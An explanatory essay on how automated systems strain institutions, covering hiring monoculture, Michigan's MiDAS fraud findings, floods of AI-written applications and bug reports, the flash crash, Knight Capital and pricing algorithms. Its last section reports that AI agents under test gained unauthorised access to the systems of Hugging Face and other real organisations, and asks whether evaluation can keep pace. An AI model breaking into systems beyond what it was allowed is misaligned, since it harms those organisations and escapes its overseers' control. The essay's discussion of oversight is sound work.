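An unfair rejection does less damage when the applicant can try elsewhere. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) describes human deciders' criteria as a mixture of good, bad and arbitrary, and an applicant who runs into one recruiter's strange dislike can usually find a recruiter without it. One system can replace thousands of these deciders. Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision doesn't necessarily wrong the person it affects. They are concerned about the same algorithm, or several algorithms built on the same data, making decisions in many places, because a person misjudged for no good reason can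 then lose a whole range of opportunities.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with the résumés, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20 ≈ 0.003). If all 20 used the same model and job description, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random, around 20% got none, which is much closer to the figure for independent random choices but still about 60 times as high.

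Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job. A more serious limitation is that the simulation compares the models with random choice rather than with human recruiters. Recruiters tend to like the same universities and distrust the same career gaps, so their rejections overlap too. The simulation shows that different models leave out many of the same people, but not that they leave out more people than human recruiters would.

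Shared algorithms can hurt employers as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms using the same algorithm can collectively end up with worse employees, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. The paper uses the term "monoculture" for many deciders relying on the same algorithm.

Two firms want the same outstanding applicant from a large pool. A firm's own recruiter picks that person half the time, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent. An algorithm picks the right person 60% of the time. When its first choice is wrong, its second choice is right 30% of the time. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and the other firm then takes its favourite of those who remain. Each firm's chance of getting the outstanding applicant is:

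| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 37.5% | 35% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 36% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 36% chance, compared with 37.5% if both keep their recruiters. When the algorithm has just made a mistake for the first firm, it helps the second firm little, whereas a second recruiter would bring a fresh opinion.

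The loss in this example is small and would disappear if the algorithm were somewhat better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much certain hiring markets can lose overall. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to total welfare in those markets, but leaves open how harmful it is in other models.

In Kim and colleagues' simulated markets, firms using language models were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they were split among the latest models from five companies. Those models were more alike than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy mattered more. Employers can't assume that variety is worth using worse models.

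Applicants' results were more mixed. Those who got jobs liked them better when every firm used the same model, because a favoured applicant had offers from many firms and could choose between them. A single model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which is fairer to people who don't have time to send many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

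These markets had 60 applicants and 30 jobs, so roughly half the applicants would go without a job whatever method firms used. Monoculture changes which applicants those are. If firms use different methods, someone they misjudge this year has a reasonable chance next year, but if they all keep using the same model, it will probably misjudge that person again. An average over all applicants can improve even while those people are much worse off. Firms could give them a better chance, with little loss of accuracy, by choosing at random among applicants whom the model rates about equally.

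### Fraud accusations in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS applied fixed rules that people had written in advance and, unlike a language model, it could not interpret a claimant's explanation. It is still a good example of what can happen when one faulty method decides a very large number of cases, because everyone who met the conditions of a bad rule got the same bad result.

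MiDAS decided for itself which claims were fraudulent instead of just passing suspicious ones to staff. It also reviewed six years of earlier claims, some dating back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later admitted that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions. The state made this worse by automatically imposing large fines and penalties.

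Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and a first state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The AI Incident Database reports that about 40,000 people were accused. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says 40,000 were wrongly accused, but that seems to be the total number accused.

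The 93% applies to findings that no human had reviewed. By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of the roughly 50,000 findings were false, and it was still checking others. If those 20,000 were 93% of the unreviewed findings it had checked, it had checked about 22,000. David Blanchard, a lawyer for the claimants, expected more than 35,000 people to have their findings reversed. Any of these figures means that most of the people MiDAS accused without human review had not committed fraud.

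A human investigator could have applied an equally bad rule, but at three hours a case, one investigator working full time would have decided fewer than 1,300 cases in those 23 months. Colleagues with other ideas about fraud might also have noticed the problem, whereas no such colleagues were deciding cases alongside MiDAS. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically, also applied one faulty method to a great many people.

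Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reported that by January 2017 the agency's director had been reassigned and its staff had moved away from the automated system. In February the state settled a federal lawsuit brought by the United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several of the accused. According to Bridge Michigan, the settlement held the state to an earlier promise to review every fraud case the computer had generated, and required it to give people proper notice of accusations and time to respond.

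Compensation took much longer. Claimants had filed a separate class action in 2015, and in summer 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to money, according to Michigan Public (2022). That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later. The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, so some of the wrongly accused got nothing from it.

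Turning off the automatic findings protected future claimants immediately, but it didn't help people already accused through MiDAS. People still had to review about 40,000 cases. At an hour each, that would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

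## What happens when applications, letters and complaints no longer take effort?

Michigan's agency could accuse people faster than anyone could review the accusations. Similarly, AI now lets people outside an institution write applications and complaints faster than its staff can read them. A reader also learns less about the sender from a well-written letter, since almost anyone can now produce one.

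In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used education to explain why effort can be informative. Employers can't tell how productive an applicant will be, but suppose a degree takes less effort for productive people than for others. If only productive people then find a degree worth getting, employers have a reason to pay graduates more, even if the degree taught them nothing useful. Economists call such a degree a costly signal. The same theory has a long history in biology, as Stafford notes in *When trusted signals collapse*.

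### One hour or five

Suppose a tailored cover letter raises an applicant's chance of getting a job by ten percentage points, and the job is worth $1,000 to them. The letter is then worth $100. A suited applicant knows the work and writes the letter in an hour. An unsuited one has to read up on it first and takes five hours. If both value an hour at $40, the letter costs the suited applicant $40 and the unsuited one $200, so only the suited applicant writes it. The letter separates them because

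cost to the suited < value of the letter < cost to the unsuited.

If 20 of 100 applicants are suited to a job and only they write tailored letters, the employer can ignore everyone else. If AI cuts the time needed to write a letter to one minute, worth about 67 cents, all 100 applicants send one, and an employer who picks a letter at random has a 20% chance of finding someone suited. The suited applicants still have to spend the minute, because leaving out the letter would make them look worse than the rest.

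Even if AI kept the fivefold difference, that would not help much. A letter would cost 67 cents if it took one minute and $3.33 if it took five, both far below $100.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied what happened to this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal, like a cover letter.

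Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on a job post and their application. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that time averaged only about a minute and a half, including reading the post. The measure is rough because it can't separate time spent on the application from time spent on other things, and they had usable times for only 70% of applications.

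To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, the researchers had a language model score it from 0 to 18 using nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had understood the aim of the task. Questions about the particular job counted double, and a proposal got no points for them if the freelancer had copied it almost word for word from another application.

Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. The same freelancer scored higher on proposals that took longer. Freelancers who spent longer were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. An increase of one standard deviation in score, about three points, improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149.

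In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those that took longer now tended to score lower. By the spring of 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth only $15 to a freelancer, and scores no longer predicted whether the person hired would do the job well. The time spent on a proposal still predicted this almost as strongly as before, but employers can't see how long a proposal took.

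### Who would get the jobs

Galdin and Silbert's estimates of who gets hired come from a simulation. They built a model of the market before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals and kept everything else the same. Comparing hiring before and after ChatGPT would not have isolated the effect of the proposals, because AI may also have changed how productive freelancers are and which jobs employers post.

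In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This happened because employers had to rely more on price, and able freelancers tended to have higher costs. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were hardly affected overall, because they hired less able people but paid them less.

The actual effect in 2024 was probably smaller, because the simulation treats proposals as useless and employers still gave them some weight. Galdin and Silbert also inferred "ability" from freelancers' bids and the time they spent on proposals, so a good programmer who wrote hurried proposals between shifts at another job could count as a bad one. Employers did not obviously start choosing on price alone. The lowest bidder won 24% of awarded jobs before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, although the comparison is hard to interpret because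 each job had about twice as many bidders in the later period.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. This fits the Freelancer.com data from before ChatGPT, when employers paid more for applicants who tailored their proposals to the job, but not noticeably more for good English or a professional tone. The result may not hold for tools that also tailor the letter, as Freelancer.com's own tool did.

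### More applications for the same places

When applying costs less, it becomes worthwhile to apply for things you probably won't get. If an application costs $40, a $1,000 job is worth applying for when the chance of getting it is at least 4%. If it costs 67 cents, a chance of one in 1,500 is enough. The average job on Freelancer.com attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers seriously considered about 12 of the 29 and 17 of the 63.

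Research funders have had a similar problem. Twelve of them received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), and applications for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Proposals for one European Innovation Council scheme rose from 257 in 2023 to 611 in 2025, according to SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing*.

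Naddaf (2025) reported in *Nature* that applications to the UK's central research funder had almost doubled since 2017–18. AI is probably only part of the reason, since the first five of those years came before ChatGPT. Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools* also points to other causes, and reports success rates as low as 2% in some European calls.

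Researchers may not save much time by using AI to write grant applications. The British funder's success rate fell from 36% to 19%, so the average grant now takes about 5.3 applications instead of 2.8. If AI halved the time it takes to write each one, then for each grant awarded, researchers would spend nearly as long writing as before and reviewers would have almost twice as much to read.

A sudden rise in filings can also hurt people who had no part in it. When immigration appeals surged in two American courts, people with unrelated civil appeals became less likely to win.

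### Caps on grants and papers

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, responded with a quota. Since the 25 September 2025 deadline, it has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year, except for training and conference grants. NIH (2025) says that AI tools had enabled individual researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

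NIH also says that relatively few researchers averaged more than six applications a year, so the quota stops extreme cases but does little about growth spread over many people. If 1,000 researchers each went from two applications a year to four, the reviewers' load would double without anyone reaching the limit.

NIH also refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed". This is harder to enforce than a quota, because someone has to establish how the researcher wrote the text. The University of California, San Francisco requires its researchers to certify that they have complied, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The threat of a misconduct investigation may deter some people, but someone who used AI can sign the certificate about as easily as someone who didn't.

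To limit repeat applications, the European Research Council planned to make some unsuccessful applicants wait up to three years before reapplying. More than 1,000 researchers objected that this would favour safe ideas and penalise people early in their careers, according to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026). The council then changed the rules. AERG, an association of the council's grant holders, welcomed the change in *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals* (2026), but acknowledged that the rise in applications had put the council in a difficult position.

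arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has tried several methods. In 2025 it began to require that a journal or conference accept computer-science review articles and position papers, after peer review, before their authors could submit them. This saves arXiv's moderators work by relying on reviewers elsewhere. Since January 2026 first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, where an email address at a reputable institution used to be enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). And authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports.

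### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its developers used to run a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. In 2025 and early 2026 it attracted so many worthless AI-written reports that they ended it on 1 February 2026, as Stenberg (2026), the project's founder, recounts in *High-Quality Chaos*. A quota or a fee makes junk harder or more expensive to send. Ending the bounty instead reduced what anyone could gain by sending it.

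The junk almost disappeared, but by April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. Of these, 15 to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. AI tools were getting better at the same time, and people from more than 20 other software projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, so the end of the bounty may not explain the improvement.

Good reports turned out to be exhausting too. Someone has to verify each real flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared and publish an explanation. In May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on these reports and might have to cut his hours. The effort of writing a report had kept out bad ones but had also limited the number of good ones,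 so better AI did not solve the problem.

Still, a good security report to curl is worth more than another good job application, because developers can fix every flaw that someone reports, but only one applicant can get the job. If the developers turn reports away, attackers may find the same flaws with the same tools.

curl nevertheless took no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*. He feared an avalanche when it reopened in August, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. The relief was brief. By *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* there was an extensive queue again, most of it from a single company, Aisle.

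### Effort as a sign of care

An apology or a letter of condolence seldom contains much that the recipient didn't know. Part of its value is that the sender spent time writing it. Someone who cares is more willing to spend an hour on a letter than someone who doesn't, so a thoughtful letter can be evidence of concern. If the same letter takes ten seconds, an indifferent sender may be willing to write it too.

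Readers seem to value a message differently when AI might have written it. In *Labor market signals*, recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. This doesn't establish that they valued the time spent writing, because a good letter written without AI is also evidence that the applicant can write. That ability matters to an employer but hardly matters to a grieving friend, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about condolences.

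Researchers could test whether the sender's time itself matters by showing people the same AI-drafted apology and telling some that the sender spent an hour revising it and others that the sender spent ten seconds. If both groups reacted the same way, their objections would have to be to something else, perhaps a suspicion that the words don't express what the sender feels.

The Freelancer.com data suggest that readers have some reason to care how long a sender spent writing. Freelancers who took longer over a proposal still did better work after ChatGPT arrived, so the time still reflected something about how they would treat the job. But it is hard for senders to prove they put in that time, because someone who doesn't care about the job can also claim to have written every word themselves.

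Cover letters pose the same difficulty because employers also use them to judge how much an applicant wants the job. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* describes AI as weakening signals of both quality and interest. To show interest, an applicant may now have to do something that still takes time, such as turning up in person.

### The people effort kept out

A signal works well when its cost depends mainly on the quality the reader cares about, but the cost of writing also depends on free time, money and command of the language. In the earlier example, a suited applicant with a second job and small children might value an evening hour at $150. The letter is worth only $100, so they don't write it. An unsuited applicant with free afternoons might value an hour at $15 and spend five hours, or $75, on theirs, so the employer gets a letter only from the unsuited applicant.

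After ChatGPT's release, newcomers who had never won a job on Freelancer.com sent 21% of the applications, up from 13%. Their share of the applications that employers seriously considered rose from 8% to 15%. But the average application was less than half as likely to succeed as before, so newcomers did not necessarily get more work.

Easy translation helps people who don't write in English take part, but it also led arXiv to require a full English version of every paper from February 2026, according to Physics Today (2026). More than 45 comments on arXiv's announcement opposed the rule, a record for the site.

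Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to persuade from writing to inform, and expect AI to do more good when people write to inform. That seems right for complaints and appeals. A Nevada claimant with a strong case and poor English gains a great deal from help in setting out the dates and documents, and the referee gets a clearer file. The loss of effort matters to an employer who was using it as a test, but not to a referee, who is supposed to decide on the evidence.

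### What could replace effort

Every replacement for effort also keeps out some people who deserve a hearing.

| Replacement | People it may wrongly keep out | Staff time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | people with little money | very little |
| Quota | people with many good ideas | very little |
| Waiting period after a rejection | people early in their careers | very little |
| Proof of identity | people without documents, or who fear retaliation | some |
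| Endorsement | people without contacts in the field | little, but endorsers give their own time |
| Interview | people who are nervous or can't take time off | a lot |
| Supervised test | people who can't travel or who work slowly | a lot |

A fee can deter unsuited applicants without deterring suited ones, even though everyone pays the same amount. Suppose a job is worth $1,000 to applicants, and a suited applicant has a 10% chance of getting it while an unsuited one has a 1% chance. Applying is then worth an average of $100 to the suited applicant and $10 to the unsuited one, so a $30 fee deters the unsuited one, as long as applicants have a realistic idea of their chances. But the fee also deters suited applicants who can't afford it, which makes it a poor choice for appeals over unemployment benefits, where the people appealing have usually just lost their income.

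A quota is fairer to people without money, and it encourages everyone to send their best work. It is less suitable for complaints, because a tenant whose landlord breaks the rules seven times has seven valid complaints. Quotas also depend on proof of identity, because otherwise one person can apply under several names. Proof of identity achieves little without a quota, since a researcher can still send 40 applications under their own name.

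Endorsement comes closest to the old signal, because an established scientist has to put in some time and risk some of their reputation on a newcomer. It works badly for an outsider who has a good paper but isn't known to any established scientist.

Interviews and supervised tests are probably the hardest for an applicant to hand over to AI, but they take time that the institution is short of. The average Freelancer.com job pays about $108 and attracts 63 applicants, so interviewing each of them for 15 minutes would take almost 16 hours. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could instead hire people for short trials and learn from their work. At these prices a trial may well be cheaper than the interviews, but the employer still has to choose which of the 63 to try first.

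## What happens when machines act faster than people can respond?

Someone responsible for software that is already trading shares may have only minutes to respond before the harm is done, whereas an employer with 63 applications can leave them until Monday. Financial markets have the longest record of machines acting too fast for people to respond, because computers took over much of the trading well before AI agents existed.

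### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and share trading, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

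Share indices were already down more than 4% that day. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 to 3:00 pm | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
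| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within milliseconds, sell about 2,000 E-minis they have just bought |
| 2:45:28 pm | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-minis remain, under 1% of the number that morning, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 3:08 pm | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

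The fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. That rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are many buyers. But at one point high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts within seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, much of it by passing the same contracts back and forth. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so the rule called for selling nearly eight times as fast, even though buyers were disappearing.

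The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Some individual shares moved far more, trading at a penny or at $100,000. Market makers, firms that must always offer to buy and sell, had posted these prices as placeholders, not expecting anyone to trade at them. Many of the sellers were ordinary customers who had left instructions to sell automatically if a price dropped. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at least 60% above or below the price before the crash.

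The fund company's order seems too small to explain the crash by itself, since it made up only 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price is about to move, these traders take the last few contracts available at the old price before slower traders can. On a calm day this makes the price move a few milliseconds earlier, but on 6 May it used up the remaining buyers sooner and pushed the price down further. The evidence covers only four days of trading, and the researchers could not measure what the fast traders cost everyone else because the futures regulator had closed academic access to the data.

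### Pausing the market

The five-second pause gave potential buyers' software time to place orders, though it was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' finding that a pause allows traders to reconsider their strategies and "algorithms to reset their parameters".

The E-mini stabilised as soon as trading resumed, while many individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. This suggests the pause helped, but it is one event, and buyers might have stepped in at that price anyway. Regulators soon began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every American exchange. Stopping it on only one exchange would have sent the same orders to the others.

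Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading. They prefer this to taxing fast traders, who would probably pass the cost on to slower investors. But traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it, and anyone who urgently needs cash can't sell during it. A fixed threshold also can't distinguish a price fall caused by a malfunction from one that may be justified, such as a 10% fall in a company's shares after its factory burns down.

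### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The flash crash involved many firms' programs reacting to one another. On 1 August 2012 a single firm lost more than $460 million because of its own software. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error back nine years:

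1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on SMARS's servers. The setting that had once turned on Power Peg now turned on the new software. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
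4. From 8:01 am on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
5. The market opened at 9:30. On the eighth server, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg, which kept sending new orders after it had filled the original ones.
6. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

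Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also paid or received the wrong price.

Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. But the monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the firm's limits. The account where the trades were accumulating had a limit of $2 million, which nothing enforced. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second:

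| Trading stops after | Unwanted positions |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million |
| 1 minute | $150 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion |

Even someone who noticed the problem, understood it and shut everything down within a minute would have been far too late to keep Knight within the limit. People had time to act earlier, because the first email arrived an hour and a half before the market opened.

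### Limits before the trade

A limit that software enforces before an order leaves the firm works as fast as the trading software it restrains. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have such controls. The controls must block orders that look wrong or duplicated, and orders that would put the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

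Knight should already have been following this rule. Before it took effect, staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistook test data for real prices. The firm responded with changes aimed at that particular mistake. Five months later its chief executive signed the certificate, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

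The SEC concluded that a second technician's check could have prevented the loss. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The firm paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under Rule 15c3-5, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

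An automatic limit would almost certainly have contained this error, since it would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. The case can't show how much the market access rule has achieved overall, because losses that limits prevent are rarely investigated. The level of the limit also matters, since a broker that handles a tenth of American share trading can't stop everything at $2 million. At the same steady rate, a limit of $200 million would have taken effect after about 80 seconds. Limits would probably have done less in the flash crash, because the fund company intended to sell $4.1 billion of contracts.

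### Removing the reward for being first

Pauses and limits contain a problem once it has started. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim propose making speed less profitable for traders. They would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then processes them together at a single price.

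Suppose a market maker offers a share at $100.00, and news arrives that makes it worth $100.05. In a continuous market, the first trader to respond buys at the old price and makes five cents a share. A trader who responds a microsecond later gets nothing. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If the offer is still there, everyone who has seen the news can bid for it, which pushes the price towards $100.05. The profit goes to the highest bidder, regardless of who bid first.

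Faster traders still have some advantage when news arrives just before an auction. If one trader is a millisecond faster than another and auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, then for about 1% of news, only the faster one can respond before the next auction. In a continuous market, the faster trader would respond first every time.

According to *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, faster technology has not eliminated the profits from these races, so firms keep paying for more speed. Budish and colleagues also argued in a letter to the futures regulator that batching would leave more orders waiting in the market, which should make small flash crashes less likely. Their trading data are good evidence that the races exist, but the benefits of batching are a prediction. A tenth of a second is also far too short for a person to step in, and Knight's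 unwanted orders would have gone into the auctions like any others.

### Higher prices without an agreement

Speed can also cost customers money even when the software works as intended. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. The fastest reacted quickly to slower rivals' price changes. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones charged about 30% more.

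The fast retailers' speed may have raised everyone's prices, even though it makes them look more competitive. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of two retailers that would each charge $15 if neither used an algorithm. One programs its website to always charge $3 less than the other. If the slower retailer stays at $15, the faster one charges $12, and if the slower one cuts its price, the faster one immediately cuts its own again. Since the slower retailer can't gain customers by undercutting, it raises its price to $20, and the faster one charges $17.

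These prices follow from a simple formula for demand. Suppose each retailer sells

510 − 22 × its own price + 10 × its rival's price

packets a week and, for simplicity, has no costs.

| Slower retailer's price | Faster retailer's price | Slower retailer's profit | Faster retailer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| $15 | $12 | $4,500 | $4,752 |
| $20 | $17 | $4,800 | $5,712 |

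If the faster retailer's price stayed at $17, the slower one could cut its own to about $15.45 and earn $5,255. Because the rule responds automatically, the slower retailer's best price is instead $20. The two companies have not agreed on anything or even spoken, so a law against price-fixing doesn't obviously apply.

Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices across the five retailers by 5% and their profits by 10%. These figures come from a simulation that compares the retailers with hypothetical ones that all set prices at the same time. Speed may not explain all of the observed price gaps, because a retailer with good software may also have cheaper warehouses. Fast reactions to rivals are better evidence for the theory. The data cover only one kind of product.

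In principle, prices can rise even further if every retailer has a fast algorithm. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules based on rivals' prices can then support prices as high as a cartel's. If the rules are poorly chosen, prices can keep rising. One bookseller on Amazon set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of changes raised the price by about 27%, and the price of a book about flies eventually reached nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, reaching that price would take about 52 rounds. Someone changing the price by hand would surely have stopped much earlier.

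The Brookings article suggests limiting how often retailers can change prices, perhaps to once a week, or forbidding them to base prices on their rivals'. With a weekly limit, a price cut could win customers for several days before rivals responded. But retailers would respond more slowly to changes in demand, and might charge more to cover that risk.

### Judging before the facts exist

Traders want quick answers, but when software judges people, a quick answer may come too early. In *Decision Time*, Susser (2022) distinguishes four aspects of algorithmic speed: duration, timing, frequency and lived time.

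Duration is how long it takes to reach a judgment. In one of Susser's examples, someone posts "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" on social media, and software can immediately classify it as a threat. Later posts may reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. The information needed to judge the message correctly doesn't exist yet when the software judges it, so a better model or a longer chain of reasoning might not help. In the stopping model, some errors remained however long the decider thought, but here waiting could remove some errors because new facts arrive.

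Waiting is dangerous if the threat is real. One compromise is to hide the message for a few hours and postpone any lasting penalty, but hiding it could cut short a conversation that would have cleared things up.

Timing here means whether judgment comes before or after the act. A bank can stop a suspicious payment before it goes through, and an ignition lock can keep a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Fast software makes such prevention possible in many more situations. Susser draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who warned that near-perfect enforcement also enforces the mistakes in a rule. It also prevents harmless breaches that the supposed victim would have tolerated, such as a fan sharing a song and giving the band free publicity.

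Checking more often whether someone has broken a clear rule mostly makes the check more precise. For broader assessments, such as creditworthiness, Susser thinks constant checking changes the nature of the judgment. Someone who has a bad week and then recovers may look fine in an annual review, whereas a daily score can penalise them before they recover. Frequent checks also create more chances for error. If each check wrongly flags 1% of innocent people and the errors are independent, daily checks flag about 97% of them at least once a year, compared with 1% for an annual check.

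Lived time is how the person being judged experiences the decision process. People need time to understand a decision before they can learn from it or challenge it. Susser admits that this part of the argument is more speculative, and he doesn't claim that slower is always better. American law promises defendants a speedy trial, partly because an innocent person may be in jail until it ends. The Nevada claimants waiting months for a ruling would be unlikely to want a longer delay.

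### Can oversight keep up with AI development?

The people responsible for AI systems can also be slow to discover what those systems have done. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack, which took place on 11–13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed it and a week before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

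Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

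Part of the worry is that companies may build AI models faster than people can check them. Suppose a company finishes a more capable model every two months, and evaluators need three months to check each one. By the end of a year, a single team would have checked four of the six models. A second team could clear the backlog, but each check would still finish a month after the next model was ready. If the company uses each model to help build the next, a problem in one may affect its successor before anyone has found it. These figures are invented, and the time real checks take varies a great deal. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build and check their models, and each company to name someone with the power to stop a model.

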